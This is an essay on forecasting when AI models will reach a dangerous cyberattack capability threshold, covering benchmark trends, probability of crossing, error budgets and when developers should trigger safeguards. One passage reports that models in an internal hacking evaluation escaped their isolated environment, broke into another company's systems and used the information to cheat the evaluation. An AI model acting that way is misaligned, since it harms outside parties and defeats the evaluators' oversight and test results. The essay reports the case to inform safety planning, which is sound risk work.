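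Better defence can also increase the number of recorded attacks, even without more attacks taking place. The new tools are noisy and so easy to detect, according to the NCSC's November post. As more organisations learn to recognise them, the count will include AI-assisted attacks that would once have gone unnoticed or unexplained. If attackers switch to quieter tools, the count may fall even though the attacks continue.

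These responses also make official forecasts harder to judge. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years and calls for urgent investment in resilience. If organisations invest, fewer attacks may succeed, and the prediction could look too pessimistic even if it was right about what AI models could do.

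## Putting a date on a capability threshold

To put a date on a capability threshold, a forecaster has to combine a curve for test scores with evidence about what those scores mean. For example, a developer might want to know when its models will be able to take over a defended company network without human help. This scenario and all its numbers are invented.

### An event that someone can observe

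Forecasters have to restate a threshold defined in words as an event before they can put a date on it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what an evaluation should specify, including the harmful outcome, who is attempting it, what resources they already have and which obstacle the model removes. Who is attempting it matters because the same model may give a trained team the last thing it lacked and still leave a novice far from success.

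Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold event for cyberattacks based on *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company. A model crosses the threshold if it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using at most 100 million tokens. The definition includes the token budget because raising it from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

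A single success in ten attempts is enough to meet their statistical rule. The rule requires only that the lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval be above zero, and one success in ten puts it at 0.25%. Requiring a lower end above 5% would take three successes in ten. That stricter rule would have missed GPT-5.5, which completed the attack twice, so it gives more certainty but a later warning unless testers run more attempts.

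In the example, the developer chooses the stricter rule, which sets the threshold at three or more complete takeovers in ten attempts on a specified defended network, with 100 million tokens per attempt. A model with a true success rate of 10% would reach the threshold by luck 7% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 50% would reach it about 95% of the time.

### Tests that a model without the ability would fail

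While every model scores zero on the takeover test, its scores show no trend, so the developer also needs easier tests on which scores are already rising. A pass is stronger evidence that a model has the ability if models without it would rarely pass.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and that a model with it passes a test 95% of the time. If models without it pass half the time, a pass raises that chance to only 32%. If they pass 5% of the time, a pass raises it to 83%. A fail lowers it to 1 or 2% in both cases. A quiz about hacking is therefore not enough for the developer, because a model could pass it on knowledge alone.

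Anterola and colleagues also want a test to be unsaturated, confirmed by independent testers and closely related to the harm. They rejected Cybench because models already scored about 93%, and preferred the number of steps completed on *The Last Ones*, where the best average was 22 steps. In biology they found no test that met all their criteria and covered an attack from start to finish.

The developer settles on 200 exercises, in each of which a model has to break into a practice system it hasn't seen before.

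### A date for the score

The best model solved 6% of the exercises two years ago and 17% a year ago, and today's best model solves 40%. The developer's best guess is that a model needs a score of about 75% to take over the network. The table shows when several curves, each fitted to the three scores, reach 75%.

| Method | Years from now |
|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | 1.3 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 90% | 1.5 |
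| Logistic, ceiling of 80% | 2.2 |
| Cumulative normal | 1.5 |
| Gompertz | 2.1 |
| Last year's gain of 23 points, repeated | 1.5 |

The five curves all pass within about 2 points of every past score, so the data aren't enough to choose between them. The median of the six dates is 1.5 years.

Three scores also give a poor estimate of the slope. The developer can improve it with data from similar tests, as Wagenvoort did with data from earlier technologies. Suppose the logit has risen by 1.17 a year on this test, with a standard error of 0.3. On similar tests it has risen by 1.6 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between tests. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives 1.29 a year, which brings the first date in the table forward by about six weeks. The similar tests should include those on which progress stalled, or their average slope will be too steep.

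The developer then backtests its method by hiding the latest scores on 20 similar tests and forecasting them. Its 80% ranges contain only 14 of the 20 actual scores, or 70%. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains 70% of outcomes extends 1.04 standard deviations either side of the centre, and one that contains 80% extends 1.28. So the developer widens its ranges by a factor of 1.28/1.04, or about 1.2, which raises the standard deviation of the date from 0.4 years to 0.5. Fourteen out of 20 could be bad luck, but earlier S-curve forecasts have also had ranges that were too narrow.

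### From a score to a probability

Under a single cut-off at 75%, a model scoring 74% would count as safe and one scoring 76% as dangerous. It is more realistic to estimate the probability that a model with a given score has crossed the threshold.

The developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the exercises cover every skill a takeover needs. If they do, the required score is most likely 75%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 logits, or about a year of progress. There is a 30% chance that the exercises leave out something essential, such as hiding from a security team for days. For simplicity, the developer assumes that a model can't take over the network in that case, whatever its score.

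| Score | Probability if the exercises cover everything | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 11% | 7% |
| 60% | 28% | 20% |
| 75% | 50% | 35% |
| 90% | 82% | 57% |
| 100% | Nearly 100% | About 70% |

Even if a model gets a perfect score, there is a 30% chance that it is below the threshold, because correct answers can't show whether the test left something out. Raising the probability that the model has reached the threshold above 70% requires other evidence.

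Real experts have also given estimates well below 100% for a model with a perfect benchmark score. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about a criminal group that has already got into a large company's systems and now needs working malware. Without AI, the group had a 25% chance of success. The experts put it at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that saturates Cybench. These are estimates of the chance that one stage of an attack succeeds, not the chance that a model has crossed a threshold.

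The experts worked in two groups, which interpreted the test differently. For a model that could solve a task the fastest human team took four hours to finish, three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55–60%, while two in the other gave 33%. The group with the higher estimates thought such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other group argued that real malware involves many connected problems, unlike a self-contained puzzle. Only five people gave usable answers, so the range mainly shows how much informed opinions can differ.

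Experts seem to disagree more towards the top of a test. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) had nine experts estimate how AI would change one type of attack, and their estimates spread out as the test tasks got harder. It also modeled nine types of attack and found that the AI models of the time raised estimated risk above the level without AI in seven of them. Estimated risk rose significantly again at saturation. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

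An expert baseline is one of several kinds of evidence that could replace some of this guesswork. If specialists who can take over such a network solve about 75% of the exercises, then 75% is a sensible centre for the estimate. However, specialists also have skills the exercises don't measure, so a model with the same score may be less capable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, leading models score far above expert virologists, and Anterola and colleagues treat this as a precondition for danger rather than a trigger.

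An uplift trial can supply one point on the curve. If the uncertainty around the Active Site trial's pooled estimate is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, there was about a 14% chance that the models made novices at least twice as likely to succeed. A forecaster whose threshold is a twofold benefit could therefore assign a 14% chance of having crossed it to a score of 44% on the virology test, which the trial's best model achieved. METR warns that trials may underestimate how much models help in real use, partly because better tools may appear months after a model's release.

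Past incidents can put an upper limit on the score an attacker needs. If criminals carry out an attack with a model that scored 40%, that kind of attack doesn't require more than 40%. A lack of incidents is weaker evidence, because attackers may not have tried or investigators may not have noticed. Anterola and colleagues point out that there are no sophisticated modern biological attacks to check the estimates against.

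*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes how to combine such evidence. Experts give a range for each part of a scenario, such as the number of attackers or their chance of success, and a simulation combines those ranges into a range for the total harm. It also cites researchers who estimated how much the risk would change if a future trial had a particular result. Writing down such estimates before a trial makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

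### Saturated before it is dangerous

A model can be good at every step of a task and still usually fail the whole task. Suppose a takeover has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model has a 95% chance at each one, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the takeover is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. These two models would score 95% and 99% on a test of single steps, and that difference can look minor when the test is saturated.

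Second chances weaken this argument considerably. The table starts from 95% per step.

| Conditions | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| No retries or help | 36% |
| One retry per step, if the model notices half its failures | 59% |
| A person fixes four out of five failures | 82% |
| One retry per step, if the model notices every failure | 95% |

Retries help most if the model checks its work and its failures are due to chance. If half the failures have causes that a retry can't fix, the last figure falls from 95% to 59%. A failed step may also alert a defender, and a laboratory mistake may take days to show. But an attacker who doesn't care which company they attack can start again with another. If each attempt has a 36% chance of success, five independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success.

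Alternative routes help an attacker too. If a deceptive email has a 30% chance of getting into a network and a software flaw independently has the same chance, the chance that at least one works is 51%. Anterola and colleagues combine alternative routes this way within a stage, and multiply the probabilities of stages that must all succeed. Treating each stage as having only one route underestimates the attack's chance of success.

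The same paper's results for *The Last Ones* show that the average number of steps a model completes is a poor guide to how often it completes the whole attack. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both averaged 22 of the 32 steps, but GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. If every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, an average of 22 would imply a 97.6% chance of success per step and a 46% chance of completing the attack. With only ten attempts per model, neither result clearly contradicts that 46% figure. The average for Mythos Preview may also come from an earlier version, which completed three attempts.

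### Dangerous before it is saturated

A model can also be dangerous while it still fails most of a test, because an attacker may need only one success. Suppose a model can exploit 5% of the flaws on a test, and a real network has 30 comparable flaws. If success on each flaw is independent of the others, the chance that the model can exploit at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

An average score can also hide a skill that the model has mastered. A score of 40% on the developer's exercises might mean that the model solves two in five of every kind, or that it solves every exercise of the kinds an attacker needs and none of the others. The developer should therefore report scores by type of exercise. People can also do the parts of an attack that the model can't, as they did in the extortion campaign of August 2025, when the best models were still well short of saturating Cybench.

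### Adding the errors

The date of real harm is the date of the score, corrected for the error in the link between score and threshold, plus the delay before someone uses the ability. Suppose the standard deviations of these three parts are 0.5 years, 1 year and 1 year. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, and the total is

√(0.5² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5 years.

A perfect curve fit would remove the 0.5-year error but reduce the total only to √2, or 1.4 years. Halving the error in the link would reduce it to 1.2 years. An uplift trial that halved the uncertainty about what a score means would therefore help the developer more than perfect knowledge of future scores.

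If the average delay is a year, the central estimate for real harm is 2.5 years from now, with a 95% range from the recent past to more than five years ahead. This estimate applies only if the exercises cover everything a takeover needs. In the 30% of cases where they don't, they can't be used to estimate a date.

The errors may not be independent either. Faster progress could make models reach the score earlier and also give attackers cheap models sooner. If all three errors always had the same sign and were equally extreme, the total would be 2.5 years.

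The delay can also be zero. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. This harm occurred during testing, before any release, so a developer that starts counting from the release date would have been too late.

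There is often a delay between models crossing the threshold and outsiders being able to use them for attacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this a "defender's window", in which defenders can use advanced models before such abilities become widely available to attackers. A government planning to strengthen its networks needs to forecast how long that window will last, but a developer that has promised safeguards at the threshold can leave the delay out of its forecast. In the example, the chance that models have crossed the threshold is 23% a year from now, 47% after two years and 64% after three.

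### When to act

Acting late leaves people exposed to a dangerous model, but acting early costs money and inconveniences legitimate users. Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

Suppose a month without safeguards after the threshold is nine times as bad as a month of unnecessary safeguards before it. If P is the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer should switch the safeguards on once 9P is greater than 1 − P, which happens when P rises above 10%. A 10% probability corresponds to a score of about 45%. The best model should reach that score in two or three months, long before it reaches the 75% that the developer considers the most likely requirement.

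Allowing time to prepare moves the date even earlier. If the safeguards take nine months to build, work should start when the best model scores about 25%, the score expected nine months before the trigger. The best model passed that score almost seven months ago, so the developer is already late.

The right trigger also depends on whether the developer can undo a release. METR argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if the company can tighten its safeguards afterwards and misuse is unlikely. But nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them. If responding late is 99 times as bad as responding early for such a release, the acceptable probability falls to 1% and the trigger falls to a score of about 18%.

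An early trigger works only if tests are frequent enough to catch it. Suppose a model scores 24%, just below the point at which preparation should start, and the next test is six months later. At the expected rate, the score will be 36% by then, leaving about four months for nine months of work. If progress is twice as fast, the score will be above 50% and past the trigger. With monthly tests, the score at the next test would be only 28%, even at double speed.

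Google DeepMind (2024) made this principle part of its first safety framework, which called for tests frequent enough to give notice before a model reached a critical level. The current version lets Google raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable. This is sensible if new evidence shows that the original threshold was too low, but a company under commercial pressure could use it to postpone action. Stating in advance what evidence would justify raising the threshold would make such misuse less likely.

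Testing on a fixed schedule isn't enough when models change between tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends stating the conditions under which each finding holds, and reviewing the finding after a new release or a serious incident. A larger token budget or better hacking tools would also give the developer a reason to test again.

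Harder tests also need lead time. On the logistic fit with a ceiling of 100%, the best score reaches 90% in 2.2 years. If a replacement takes a year to build and the developer wants another year of running both tests, work on it should start within about two months. The overlap lets the developer link the two scales while the old test can still separate models. If the developer waits until the old test saturates, the first score on the new one could already be close to 100%. This happened on AISI's hardest network, where models went straight from no successes to succeeding in every completed run.

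### Acting when a threshold can't be ruled out

Developers have mostly chosen to act before they could confirm a danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence.

Astra is the clearest case in favour of this approach. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability and applied stricter security. On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold, the first that OpenAI had placed at that level. Had OpenAI waited for confirmation, it would have worked with a Critical model under weaker safeguards until then. But one case can't show how often such caution is necessary.

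METR argues for building safeguards before a laboratory trial shows they are needed. Recent filters for biological and chemical risks probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and using them early gives a company time to reduce mistaken refusals. METR also recommends deciding in advance which trial results would make the safeguards mandatory.

Anthropic has described the main drawback from experience. In February 2026 it wrote that its models were in a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where quick tests could neither rule out the danger nor confirm it. The company applied safeguards to its own models anyway, but found that it was hard to make a strong case for industry-wide action while it was uncertain.

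Anterola and colleagues want a shared threshold to require stronger evidence than a failure to rule out the capability. In biology, they would require signs that AI substantially raises the chance of success at the hands-on stages of an attack, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet produced the necessary estimates. In their report on cyber risk, Murray and colleagues add that a company that measures only capability can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient. CSIS warns against restricting models so tightly that defenders can't use them.

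These objections are reasons not to treat a failed rule-out as proof of danger. They are much weaker against safeguards that impose little burden and that a company can later remove, because a small probability of danger is enough to justify those. Keeping a model from defenders, or asking governments to restrict a whole industry, is far more burdensome. In the example, a measure whose monthly burden equals the harm it would prevent is worth taking only when the probability of danger exceeds 50%, which corresponds to a score of about 86%.
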